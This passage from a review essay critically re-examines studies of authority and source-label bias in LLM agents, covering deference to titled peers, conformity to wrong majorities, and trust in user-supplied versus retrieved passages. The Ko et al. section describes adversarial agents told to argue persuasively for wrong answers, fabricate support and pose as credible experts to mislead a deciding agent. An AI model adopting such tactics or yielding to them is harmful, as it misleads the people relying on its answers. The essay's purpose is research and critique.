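| GPT-4o, FairEval | 1.6 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | 10.0 | 18.3 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 10.4 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 10.6 | 9.4 | 8.3 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that expert and referent roles have more influence than legitimate ones, and describe this pattern as consistent across both models. The rates support the conclusion for GPT-4o but not for DeepSeek R1, where the categories barely differ and legitimate titles have the highest rate on Topical-Chat. Each cell is based on 60 or 80 items per title, and the paper reports no significance tests. Its text also gives slightly different averages for the first row (2.8, 7.5 and 7.2).

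Ties explain much of the difference between the models. The titled agent scored the two texts equally in 12% to 45% of cases with GPT-4o, but in at most 6% with DeepSeek R1. General Public almost never ended on a tie to match the titled agent. When GPT-4o's titled agent took a side, agreement at turn 4 exceeded 90% in 17 of 18 combinations of title and dataset. With final agreement that high, the rise in agreement depends mainly on how often the two agents disagreed at the start. Excluding ties, the GPT-4o "Judge" already matched General Public's opening choice on 95.8% of FairEval items, so its influence had little room to raise agreement.

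### Who holds and who yields

To separate the effect of the title from that of the conversation, Choi and colleagues recorded discussions between two General Public agents, gave the second speaker one of the nine titles without changing the wording of the transcript, and collected the scores again.

With two General Public agents running on GPT-4o, the second agent's choice matched the first's opening choice on 91.3% of FairEval items. When the second agent had a title, it agreed with the first's opening choice less often, on between 53.8% and 73.8% of items. The opening message was the same in every case, so the drop must come mostly from the titled agent's own scoring.

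Choi and colleagues therefore attribute authority bias to the titled agent keeping its position while the other agent is flexible enough to agree with almost anyone. This means a role name in an agent's own prompt can influence a discussion even if no other agent gives the title any weight. Experiments that attach a label to a finished message can't detect this effect, because the supposed expert never has to decide whether to change its position.

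The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. On Topical-Chat, DeepSeek R1's titled agents matched the opening choice about as often as an untitled one did (85.0% to 91.7%, against 86.7%), so they were no firmer. Agreement also rose after turn 1 in the untitled pairs, which would count as authority bias under the paper's definition even though neither agent had a title. With GPT-4o on FairEval, that rise was 7.5 points, compared with an average of about 5 points for the nine titles. With DeepSeek R1, agreement rose more with titles than without on both datasets. Its untitled pairs had little room to rise on FairEval, where they started at 93.8% agreement, but on Topical-Chat they had about as much room as the titled pairs, so the larger rise there may be a real effect of the titles.

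### When the senior partner does the persuading

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) built conversations around 14 pairs of roles from real hierarchies in which the two ranks deal with each other directly, including principal and teacher, head coach and assistant coach, and bishop and priest. Human annotators confirmed that 96.5% of a sample of the paired personas differed in status.

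Each conversation in the persuasion test began with the first two turns of an existing persuasive dialogue, for example on whether to spend more on space exploration, and two agents then continued it. The persuader had the higher status in half of the conversations and the lower status in the other half. GPT-5 judged whether the other agent had been persuaded, and it agreed with human annotators on about 80% of the conversations that were checked.

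| Model | Success, lower-status persuader | Success, higher-status persuader | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 5.9 |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 2.5 |

The higher-status agent persuaded more often with every model. The gap narrowed slightly as conversations went on, from 5.9 points at turn 5 to 5.1 at turn 15 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

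Vijjini and colleagues also report that larger models are less sensitive to status. The gap fell from 6.1 points to 1.6 between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, from 4.7 to 1.8 between the small and large Qwen models, and only from 4.1 to 3.3 between two Mistral models. The Llama comparison is doubtful because the paper's turn-by-turn figures for the 70-billion version show a gap of 5.2 to 5.6 points, nearly as large as the small model's. The trend may be real, but only the Qwen comparison still strongly supports it.

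These gaps may also reflect the agents' wording as well as their labels, because a principal and a teacher may argue differently after the two opening turns. Tang and Lin rule this out for expert labels by keeping the arguments identical, but nobody has run an equivalent control for these conversations.

When the prompt defined authority bias and asked GPT-5 to avoid it, the gap closed because the model almost stopped changing its position for anyone, including persuaders with good arguments. Success rates fell to 1.6% for lower-status persuaders and 1.8% for higher-status ones.

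### A null result, and what might explain it

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) found that agents' behaviour did not vary in an orderly way with the strength of an authority. The study concerns pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each assumes the others approve. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a policy, such as a neighbourhood phase-out of petrol-powered leaf blowers. The prompts gave 16 of them private reasons to oppose it and the other four reasons to support it.

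Each scenario also specified who backed the policy, on a scale from 1 (a few people mentioned it casually) to 5 (a mandate from a chief executive or government). Conformity was the share of the 16 opponents whose public statements a keyword count classed as neutral or supportive. Averaged over eight models, it ranged from 80% at level 2 to 88% at level 1, so the weakest backing produced the most conformity. A pooled test found differences between levels (p = 0.005), but conformity did not rise or fall steadily with the level of backing, and six of the eight models showed no significant difference on their own.

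A ceiling effect is part of the explanation, because five of the eight models conformed at least 86% of the time overall, which left little room for a stronger authority to increase conformity. GPT-4o-mini, at 64%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 235B, at about 80%, had plenty of room. But if only those three responded to authority, by 5 points each, the eight-model average would move by less than 2 points. The 8-point spread between levels could therefore mask an effect as large as the ones Vijjini and colleagues measured.

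The scenarios make such an effect even harder to see. Each level has its own 20 scenarios on different topics, so topic changes along with level. The instructions for writing them required the authority to make dissent socially difficult at every level, which must have strengthened the signals that were supposed to be weak. No version removed the authority, so there is no equivalent of the anonymous condition. Changing only the sentence about who endorsed the policy would be a much fairer test.

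The authority in these scenarios also belongs to whoever endorsed the policy, and none of the 20 speakers has a rank, so it is not a source label in the usual sense. When a team leader picks option C, the title may count as evidence about which option is right. But an agent that already has reasons to dislike a leaf-blower rule learns nothing about those reasons from the association president's support for it. The endorsement changes only the social consequences of voicing that dislike, so any influence is normative, and a group norm alone may be enough to produce it. *Everyone Conforms* offers some support for this reading. When YS removed both the goal of fitting in and the statement that others seemed to approve, the models still conformed 52% to 92% of the time.

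Normative influence can still depend on who is speaking. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt contains an invented history of peers endorsing one speaker, and a second speaker wears the same colour shirt as the first. Extra conformity toward the second speaker would be hard to explain as a response to evidence, since shirt colour is irrelevant to the options.

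Whether a task has a right answer also doesn't explain why some studies found an effect and others did not. Qu and colleagues found an effect of titles on questions with a right answer, and Vijjini and colleagues found one on matters of opinion. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) randomly made one agent in each group of three an "instructor" and the others "students" for the Wason task, a reasoning puzzle with a right answer. But the instructors did not come to dominate, and the title did not help a correct instructor's answer prevail. Groups with more initially correct students gained less from discussion. The paper interprets this as a failure to use what the students knew, but such groups also had less left to gain.

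*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) cites game-development experiments by Anthropic in which a "CEO hierarchy" prompt "did not make much difference". Agents building a game can run the code to see whether it works, whereas an agent answering a multiple-choice prompt can judge its simulated peers only by their answers and titles.

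## Answers attributed to humans, to AI systems and to the model's own kind

The labels in the experiments so far describe what a source knows or what position it holds. A label can also identify the kind of source, such as a human, an AI system or a model from the agent's own family. For example, an agent that receives comments on a code change from one person and three other models can often see who wrote each comment.

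In 2026, Bajaj and Tiganj concluded that models follow human experts more than other language models, while Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, concluded that models follow AI peers more than human peers. These results are mostly compatible, because the label "domain expert" implies that the source knows the subject and "human participant" doesn't.

### Experts, friends and other models

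Bajaj and Tiganj tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 300 questions from each of three datasets. BoolQ has questions about short passages. StrategyQA has questions that require several unstated reasoning steps. ETHICS has moral judgments, where "correct" only means agreeing with the dataset's label. In each prompt, they told the model that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other LLMs had all given the same answer.

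They measure harmful conformity as the share of wrong peer answers that the model also gives. The table shows this share for nine peers. The last column is the range of error rates across the four models with no peers in the prompt.

| Dataset | Nine experts | Nine LLMs | Errors with no peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10.3% to 12.3% |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% | 3.7% to 11.3% |
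| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13.3% to 38.3% |

On BoolQ, answers attributed to nine LLMs raised the error rate by only 4 to 6 points over the rate with no peers, while answers attributed to nine experts raised it by about 25 points. Attributing the answers to nine friends instead of nine LLMs changed the rate by at most 2 points on any dataset.

In a regression on all these trials, the odds of matching the peers' answer were about 2.7 times as high with the expert label as with the LLM label, while the friend label made no reliable difference. The expert label made models more likely to follow both right and wrong answers.

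For Llama 3.3 70B on BoolQ, Bajaj and Tiganj also recorded the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. When nine peers gave a wrong answer, the log-odds moved toward it by 7.97 if the peers were labeled experts, 3.70 if they were labeled LLMs and 2.31 if they were labeled friends. A shift of 3.70 multiplies the odds by about 40, and one of 7.97 by about 2,900. Since the four models adopted the experts' wrong BoolQ answer only 36.5% of the time, Llama probably started most questions with very lopsided odds. Counting changed answers therefore misses much of a label's effect, including the gap between LLMs and friends in this test.

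### One human against one model

In the second experiment, the user reported two opposing answers, saying that a domain expert (or a friend) answered one way and adding, for instance, "I also asked an LLM and it answered YES." Bajaj and Tiganj compared the model's reply with its answer when the prompt mentioned no peers.

Models changed between 4% and 13% of their answers. When the human was an expert, 91% of the changes on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS went toward the expert. When the human was a friend, only 40%, 38% and 28% of the changes on the same datasets went toward the friend, so most went toward the LLM.

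Because each question had two possible answers, a model could change its first answer only to that of the source that contradicted it. Each question appeared twice, once with the human right and once with the LLM right, so the human contradicted the first answer in exactly half of the trials. The published figures therefore also give the percentage of first answers that models abandoned in favor of each source.

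| Dataset | Expert objects, LLM agrees | LLM objects, expert agrees | Friend objects, LLM agrees | LLM objects, friend agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 13.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| StrategyQA | 13.4 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| ETHICS | 20.6 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 13.8 |

On the two factual datasets, an expert's objection was at least ten times as effective as an LLM's. The models' preference for an LLM over a friend is less certain. On BoolQ and StrategyQA, the evidence for it is fewer than 100 changed answers per dataset across all four models, and the BoolQ difference is significant only in a one-sided test. The LLM's answer also comes second in the published example, and the paper doesn't mention swapping the order, so position might explain part of the preference.

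Llama's log-odds on BoolQ show the same pattern. They moved 2.98 toward an expert who was wrong, only 0.09 toward a friend who was wrong, and 2.48 away from a friend who was right. Part of that last shift is probably unrelated to the friend, because any report of disagreement would tend to weaken the answer the model already favoured, which was usually the right one. If the two effects add, the weakening accounts for about 1.3 of the 2.48 and the pull toward the LLM for about 1.2.

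### AI peers and human participants

Soffer and colleagues adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments from the 1950s, in which people judged the length of a line after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine multiple-choice tasks, including science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's lines.

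Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. They then asked those questions again in a new conversation that listed the answers of seven earlier participants, all giving the same wrong option with no reasons. Conformity is the share of these questions on which the model adopted the wrong option. Every case of conformity is therefore a harmful revision, and the design doesn't test whether a model would also follow the same peers to a right answer.

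Each participant's line carried a label, either "AI assistant" or "human participant". The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) also told the model that some participants were "AI assistants like you" and others were human. In a second version, the peers were either from the model's own family or GPT models. In a third, the researchers assigned the model to Group Blue and labelled the peers Group Blue or Group Green, without explaining what the groups meant.

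The first conformity rate in the table is for models that had to answer at once, and the second is for models prompted to explain their reasoning before answering. With no labels, the rates were 13.3% and 6.7%.

| Groups | Own group, at once | Other group, at once | Gap | Own group, with reasoning | Other group, with reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or human | 17.4 | 11.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
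| Own family or GPT | 16.4 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Own colour or other colour | 16.4 | 4.2 | 12.2 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

When models answered immediately, peers labelled as AI raised conformity by a statistically significant 4.2 points over unlabelled peers. Peers labelled as human lowered it by 1.4 points, which was not significant. The 5.6-point difference between the two labels has stronger statistical support (p = 0.0001).

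The boundary between AI and human increased favouritism toward the model's own group by 4.2 points over unlabelled peers, and the other two boundaries increased it by 3.1 points each. Soffer and colleagues emphasise that the AI-human increase was the strongest, but the three confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The AI-human boundary also produced the smallest gap between the two groups, because models barely discounted the human majority. They discounted the other colour by 9.1 points, although the colours meant nothing. Swapping blue and green changed the rates by less than 1 point.

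Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations for why the discount doesn't apply to human majorities. Training that rewards deference to people may offset it. Or a model may already assume that an unlabelled "Participant 1" in a study is human, in which case the human label adds nothing. If the second explanation is right, the unlabelled prompt isn't a neutral baseline for this comparison. Comparing AI and human peers directly avoids this problem.

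People show the same pattern more strongly. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues in which conformity to an obviously wrong answer rose from 32% to 58% when the answer came from the participant's own group, and fell to 8% when it came from another group.

Llama-3.2-3B distorts the averages. It conformed 40.8% of the time with unlabelled peers, compared with at most 16.9% for any other model, and every group label made it conform less. Without Llama-3.2-3B, the three own-group increases are between 3.8 and 4.6 points, and all are significant. The significance tests treat the 12 models as the sample and don't correct for multiple comparisons.

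Reasoning halved conformity to unlabelled peers and nearly removed the difference between conformity to AI peers and to human peers. Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning suppresses most identity effects, which is true when each group is compared with unlabelled peers. But when the model's own group is compared directly with the other group, a significant gap of about 3 points remains for both families and colours. Because the peers were always wrong, the experiment couldn't detect the lower willingness to accept correct answers that Qu and colleagues found.

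### One correct dissenter

In Asch's experiments, a single actor who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues tested this in language models by having one of the seven peers answer correctly. With no labels, the dissenter did not reduce average conformity (13.3% without one and 14.1% with one). The four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points less with a dissenter, and five smaller models conformed more.

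With labels, the dissenter's effect depended on its group. Models adopted a wrong answer 17.4% of the time when seven AI peers gave it, and 20.0% of the time when a human who gave the right answer replaced one of the seven. The increase was larger for families (16.4% to 21.6%) and colours (16.4% to 22.5%). A dissenter from the same group as the majority had no significant effect in any of the three versions.

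A likely reason is that a second label lets the model contrast the majority with another group. When every peer is an AI assistant, the label doesn't distinguish one answer from another, but when one peer is human, "AI assistant" identifies the majority as the model's own group. The results for majorities from outside the model's own group fit this explanation. When six GPT models were wrong and a model from the tested model's own family was right, conformity dropped from 6.9% to 3.2%. One AI peer against six humans had a smaller effect that wasn't significant.

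Soffer and colleagues warn about cases where a human reviewer objects after several AI reviewers have approved a change, and another agent decides which comments to act on. The evidence is thin. The human dissenter raised conformity by 2.5 points, with a p-value of 0.045 before any correction, but lowered it from 8.1% to 6.9% when the models reasoned first. Human reviewers also usually explain their objections, whereas the dissenter in the experiment supplied only a letter. The warning is most relevant to agents that process labelled votes without reasoning.

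### Safety credentials

Soffer and colleagues also labeled the peers by credential instead of by group. In one wording, the peers were "safety-audited" or "unaudited" agents, and in the other they were "safety-aligned" or "unaligned" systems. Neither credential bears on whether a peer can answer a science question. They also varied what they told the model about itself. The table gives conformity, in percent, to seven wrong peers when the models answered at once, averaged over the two wordings.

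| What the model learns about itself | Peers have the credential | Peers lack the credential |
|---|---|---|
| It has the credential | 23.5 | 2.9 |
| Nothing | 19.6 | 6.2 |
| It lacks the credential | 18.9 | 11.8 |

The middle row is closest to an ordinary source label, since the model has no stated relation to the peers. The credential makes a difference of 13.4 points there, more than twice the gap between AI and human peers. Even models that supposedly lacked the credential conformed more to peers who had it than to peers who also lacked it.

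The paper's abstract says that favouritism toward the model's own group stays intact under credentials, which is too strong. Sharing the lack of a credential raised conformity from 6.2% to 11.8%, still below the 13.3% for unlabelled peers. The effect of the model's own standing also depended on the wording. Models told they were "unaudited" followed audited peers 22.9% of the time, slightly more than the 20.0% for models told nothing about themselves. Models told they were "unaligned" followed aligned peers 14.9% of the time, compared with 19.2% for models told nothing. "Unaligned" may suggest an AI system that resists its instructions, so this wording may change more than group membership.

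Models in the study adopted the wrong answer most often, 35.8% of the time, when six credentialed peers were wrong, the one peer without the credential was right, and the model itself had the credential. Soffer and colleagues didn't test whether reasoning weakens the credential's effect.

### How the two studies fit together

Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts attributed answers to friends, and Soffer and colleagues' prompts attributed them to human participants, in both cases without claiming that these people knew the subject. Friends had about as much influence as LLMs when each group appeared alone, and somewhat less when one friend contradicted one LLM. Human participants had less influence than AI assistants.

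Experts were the only human sources that models deferred to more than LLMs. Bajaj and Tiganj call them "human experts", but the published prompts use "domain experts" and never the word "human". The LLM sources were not described as specialists. The comparison therefore shows that a claim of expertise increases deference, but not whether models defer more to a human expert than to an AI expert. Tang and Lin's results suggest that the claim also increases deference when an AI system makes it, since their specialist was another assistant.

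The second difference is that Soffer and colleagues told their models which group they belonged to. Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts contain nothing about the model reading them, so any preference there must come from the source's label alone. In the credential experiment, telling models that they had the credential themselves widened the gap between credentialed and uncredentialed peers from 13.4 to 20.6 points, which suggests how much such a sentence can matter. But nobody tested the AI and human labels without the membership sentence, so we can't tell how much of the 5.6-point gap comes from the word "AI" and how much from the phrase "like you".

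A small preference for AI peers could also come from a belief about accuracy, which is a simpler explanation than kinship. A language model probably is more accurate than a random study participant or a friend on reading questions and science exams, and a model that had learned this from its training text would give AI answers more weight without any sense of kinship. The colour groups show that membership alone can have a large effect, but not that it explains the preference for AI over humans. Testing an AI peer known to be unreliable would help separate the two explanations, because only kinship would lead a model to favour it somewhat.

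The effect sizes can't be compared directly. Bajaj and Tiganj's measure of harmful conformity includes questions the model would have got wrong anyway, while Soffer and colleagues discard those questions. The studies also have no models in common. In one, the user reports the answers, while in the other they appear in a list of earlier participants' answers. A fair test would vary the source's kind, its claimed expertise and the membership sentence separately, using the same models and questions.

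### Ratings and bets

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) comes closer to comparing a competent human with a competent machine. It adapts two experiments on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust an algorithm's predictions even when it outperforms a person. The first experiment measures stated trust and the second choices.

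In a test of stated trust, eight models from 2024 rated how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 100. The expert suited the task, for example a pilot for flying a plane. Every model rated the expert higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The gap widened when the prompt called the algorithm an "LLM agent" and narrowed when the prompt called it an "expert algorithm", although the human expert stayed ahead. This again suggests that part of the preference for human experts is a response to the word "expert".

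To test the model's choices, Bo and colleagues simulated a bet on six of the tasks, including diagnosing heart disease and predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. The prompt showed ten past cases with the expert's and the algorithm's predictions and the actual outcome. One of the two was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the model had to stake $100 on one of them for the next case. Each was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that ignored the labels would have chosen them equally often.

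Models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when predicting student performance or repeat offending. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm in 53% of replies and the cardiologist in 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest. When Bo and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with two algorithms and no human, the models as a group showed no consistent preference, so the bias probably comes from the human and algorithm labels.

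In January 2026, they repeated both experiments with six newer models (GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and two versions of Llama 4). They fitted the same regression to the old and new bets, using one smaller and one larger model from each family. The coefficients imply the following chances of betting on the better predictor in a typical task.

| Models | Expert better, 2024 | Algorithm better, 2024 | Expert better, 2026 | Algorithm better, 2026 |
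|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 31% | 78% | 93% | 98% |
| Larger | 68% | 97% | 96% | over 99% |

Bo and colleagues conclude that models generally choose a weaker algorithm over a better human. In the 2024 data, this was true only of the smaller models, which did so about 69% of the time. The larger models usually chose the human when the human was better, though less reliably than they chose the algorithm when it was better. By 2026, both sizes nearly always chose the better predictor. They still slightly favored the algorithm, but the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

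The newer models' ratings changed as well. Across the 27 tasks, the average gap between the expert's and the algorithm's ratings was close to zero, and only GPT-5 had a significant gap, in favour of the algorithm. Yet all six models rated the algorithm above the expert more often than the reverse. These results could both hold if the algorithm was rated slightly higher on many tasks and the expert was rated higher by a wider margin on fewer tasks. Bo and colleagues do report that models still preferred human experts for subjective and interpretive tasks. The models' ratings expressed more trust in humans than their bets did in 2024, but less in 2026.

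Differences between the two prompts help explain the mismatch between ratings and bets. The rating question gives no information about how either source has performed, so a model can answer only from general associations. The betting prompt gives ten outcomes for each source, and the best response is to count the correct ones. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they followed the two original human studies and didn't design the prompts to be directly comparable. A single scale of "trust in humans" was therefore unlikely to predict both answers, although the 2024 models that counted badly in favour of the algorithm still made a mistake.

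For the same reason, the bets are weak evidence about how an agent treats a peer's answer when it sees only a label. The ratings are closer to that situation, and their direction changed between 2024 and 2026. Bo and colleagues suggest that better reasoning and more favourable public views of AI in the training data may both have contributed, but they can't tell which did. Most of Soffer and colleagues' models are from the older generation, so their results might not carry over to newer models either.

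### The user and the database

A human can also appear in the conversation as the user. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, studied what happens in retrieval-augmented generation when a passage in the user's question contradicts a retrieved one. In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches passages from a database and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

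They started with questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia, and replaced the answer in the accompanying passage with a wrong one. A language model then reworded the altered passage, so the two versions had similar content but different wording. One version went into the user's question and the other into the retrieved text. In the paper's illustration, the database correctly names Sam Altman as the head of OpenAI, while the user has heard that it is someone called Jobs.

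Li and colleagues calculated three rates for each source:

- the share of conflicts in which the model gave a wrong answer when this source was the wrong one;
- the share of wrong answers that became correct once the other source's accurate passage joined the prompt;
- the share of correct answers that became wrong once the other source's inaccurate passage joined the prompt.

Authority bias is defined here as the absolute difference between the user's rate and the database's rate. All six models tested, including ChatGPT-3.5, Mistral and two versions of Llama 2, favoured the user's passage. In the most extreme case, a wrong passage was about three times as likely to mislead the model when it came from the user rather than the database. The user's passage also had more influence when it was correct. A later test with Llama 3 8B found the same bias.

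The title's claim about humans is broader than the evidence. The comparison is between the user and a database, but people also wrote the Wikipedia articles behind the retrieved passages, and no AI system is a source. Sycophancy may also contribute, because the human is the user, whereas Soffer and colleagues' human participants were third parties. Li and colleagues reject this explanation because their users express no personal preference and only want an accurate answer. But a user who asserts a wrong fact in the question may still seem to expect an answer consistent with it.

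Moving a passage from the database to the question also changes the surrounding text, so this is a looser test than changing one word in a label. Li and colleagues report that changing the order of the passages made no significant difference, which removes one alternative explanation. Labels can also affect which documents models cite. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models favour those labelled as human-written, even when a language model wrote them.

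Part of the bias may come from the models' difficulty in judging which of the two passages is correct, which leaves them little to go on besides the source. When Li and colleagues asked five of the models to pick the more trustworthy passage, their accuracy with the sources named was between 49% and 59%, about chance. Without the source names, four of the models did no better, but Mistral reached 74%, so naming the sources may have distracted it. When the models received only the correct passage, they answered correctly 88% to 94% of the time. The bias was stronger for numerical answers, which are hard to check against the rest of a passage, and weaker for places, where the surrounding text often reveals the error.

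This also explains why asking for more reasoning didn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues had models rate their confidence in each passage and then answer from the better one. This made the models less vulnerable to the user's errors but more vulnerable to the database's, so the two vulnerabilities became more similar, but the models got no better at finding the truth. Fine-tuning a Llama 2 model on such conflicts reduced the bias for easily detected substitutions, but not enough for the most misleading ones.

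Their remedy finds sentences in the two passages that contradict each other, splits them into single claims, checks each claim with a web search, and gives the model the resulting credibility scores along with the question. In their tests, this reduced the bias more than either fine-tuning or reasoning did. It requires extra searches and model calls for every conflict, and it can help only with claims that a search can settle.

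## Named models and stronger models: the name against the ability

A source label can also name a particular model, such as GPT-5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The name identifies the source as an AI, as "AI assistant" does, and may also suggest how capable it is, as "domain expert" does. Papers on mixed teams of models often merge the question of whether an agent defers more to a peer that really is a stronger model with the question of whether it defers more to a peer that the prompt merely describes as one.

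The answers can differ because a stronger model usually writes a different message. Its answer is right more often and its reasons may be more convincing, so it could win over agents that have no idea which model it is. Let R(writer, name) be the reversal rate when one model wrote the message and the prompt attributes it to a given name. In a pipeline that shows accurate names, the extra influence of the strong model then has two parts:

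R(strong, "strong") − R(weak, "weak") = [R(strong, "strong") − R(strong, "weak")] + [R(strong, "weak") − R(weak, "weak")]

The first bracket keeps the strong model's message and changes only the name on it, so it measures the effect of the label. The second keeps the weak model's name and changes who wrote the message, so it measures the effect of the text. If the prompt shows no names, any effect must come from the text.

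### Stronger adversaries without names

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested what they call perceived expertise. One representative agent reads an answer and a short rationale from each of five peers, then makes the final decision. Some of the peers are adversaries, told to defend a particular wrong option persuasively, even if they have to make things up. The questions came from BBQ (a test of social bias), MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions with ten options) and MetaTool (a test of whether a request needs an external tool, and which one).

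When every agent ran on the same model, most representatives withstood one or two adversaries, but their accuracy fell sharply once three of the five peers were adversaries. To test expertise, Ko and colleagues changed the model that wrote the adversaries' messages. A representative running on Qwen2.5 7B lost more accuracy to three adversaries on larger or more capable models than to three on its own model. A Qwen2.5 14B representative did better when its adversaries ran on the 7B version. GPT-4o was also a more effective adversary than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

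No label gave the representative any of this information. The prompt lists the peers in shuffled order and introduces each as "Response from agent" followed by a number. Ko and colleagues say they mean expertise inferred from the quality of the message, not from titles. But they take the idea from Hovland and Weiss, who put different names under the same article. Ko and colleagues' test varies the responses and shows no names, so it measures the effect of the text alone.

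The experiment therefore can't show that agents trust models they believe to be stronger, and hiding model names would not have protected these representatives. The direction of the harm also depends on the design, because the adversaries always argue for a wrong answer and a more capable adversary is better at misleading. A stronger peer trying to answer correctly would be right more often, and yielding to it could raise accuracy.

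Even as a test of real ability, the results are less regular than the main finding suggests. Adversaries running on Qwen2.5 14B often did more damage to a Qwen representative than adversaries running on GPT-4o, generally the more capable model. In the paper's appendix, the 14B representative also tended to do better when the adversaries ran on a different model from its own, even a more capable one. Ko and colleagues suggest that models are persuaded more by arguments from their own model family, and they found the same pattern with Google's Gemma models. Another possible reason is that models differ in how well they follow instructions to argue for something false.

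The stronger adversaries' rationales were also slightly longer, typically by fewer than ten words. Ko and colleagues consider this difference too small to matter, because the smallest increase in their separate test of length more than doubled the word count. When a single adversary's rationale grew from one sentence to three paragraphs in that test, the 7B representative lost 3 to 4 points on BBQ, and the 14B representative lost about 10 points on the BBQ questions whose context settles the answer. The extra words probably explain little of the gap between adversaries, but they may explain some of it, because the default rationale is only one sentence long.

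In a test closer to claimed ability, Ko and colleagues told three adversaries to present themselves as highly credible experts and compared the damage with that done by adversaries without the instruction. The instruction made no further difference to the 7B representative, but it further lowered the 14B representative's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and on the BBQ questions with too little context to settle the answer. Appeals to logic and emotion also lowered accuracy on those BBQ questions. The instruction changed the whole rationale, so the effect of claiming expertise can't be separated from the effect of writing in a confident style.

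### Assigned status and real ability together

Barkett's master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), varied both factors in one experiment. It adapts a 1972 study by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues, in which pairs of airmen judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white. Each airman believed that his partner held a different rank, and the researchers measured how often he kept his own judgment when the two disagreed.

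In Barkett's version, two model instances each rate the sentiment of the same film review from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Each then reads a description of its partner, sees both ratings, and rates the review again. The final prompt describes taking the partner's judgment into account as "both legitimate and valuable". A model counts as deferring if its second rating moves more than 0.01 toward the partner's first rating, so a shift from 0.80 to 0.82 counts as much as adopting the partner's rating.

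Each pair was either two instances of GPT-4.1-nano or one GPT-4.1-nano and one GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model that Barkett treats as the weaker. High status meant "senior expert and team leader", and low status meant "junior trainee". The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model deferred, with about 500 trials per row.

| Pair | Status | First model defers | Second model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
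| Two GPT-4.1-nano | First senior, second junior | 24.1 | 59.2 |
| Two GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4.1-nano senior | 37.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo senior | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None stated | 75.8 | 75.4 |

In pairs of identical models, the senior instance deferred 18 points less than under equal status, and the junior instance deferred 15 points more. In the mixed pairs, the only large change came from calling GPT-4.1-nano the senior expert, which cut its deference from 75.7% to 37.1%. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred between 74% and 78% of the time whatever its status.

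Barkett concludes that ability outweighs status. With equal status, GPT-3.5-turbo deferred 33.8 points more often than a GPT-4.1-nano instance paired with a copy of itself, while a junior label raised deference by only 15.2 points. Barkett also concludes that status works mainly by making its holder more confident. This fits Choi and colleagues' account of their debates, in which a titled agent gained influence by holding its position.

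The status wording in this experiment is stronger than the labels in most others. In a pilot that described only credentials and expertise, the two instances' deference rates differed by 6 points (p = 0.23). The gap reached 35 points after Barkett rewrote the descriptions to name a leader and specify whose judgment "takes precedence". A model that follows such wording is largely obeying an instruction, so the pilot better indicates what a credential alone would do here.

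### Whether the deference was rational

Barkett offers a rational explanation for why GPT-3.5-turbo kept deferring. When a weaker and a stronger model disagree, whatever their titles, the disagreement is good evidence that the weaker one is wrong and gives the stronger one less reason to change its answer. On this view, the models have some implicit sense of their relative ability that a status label cannot override.

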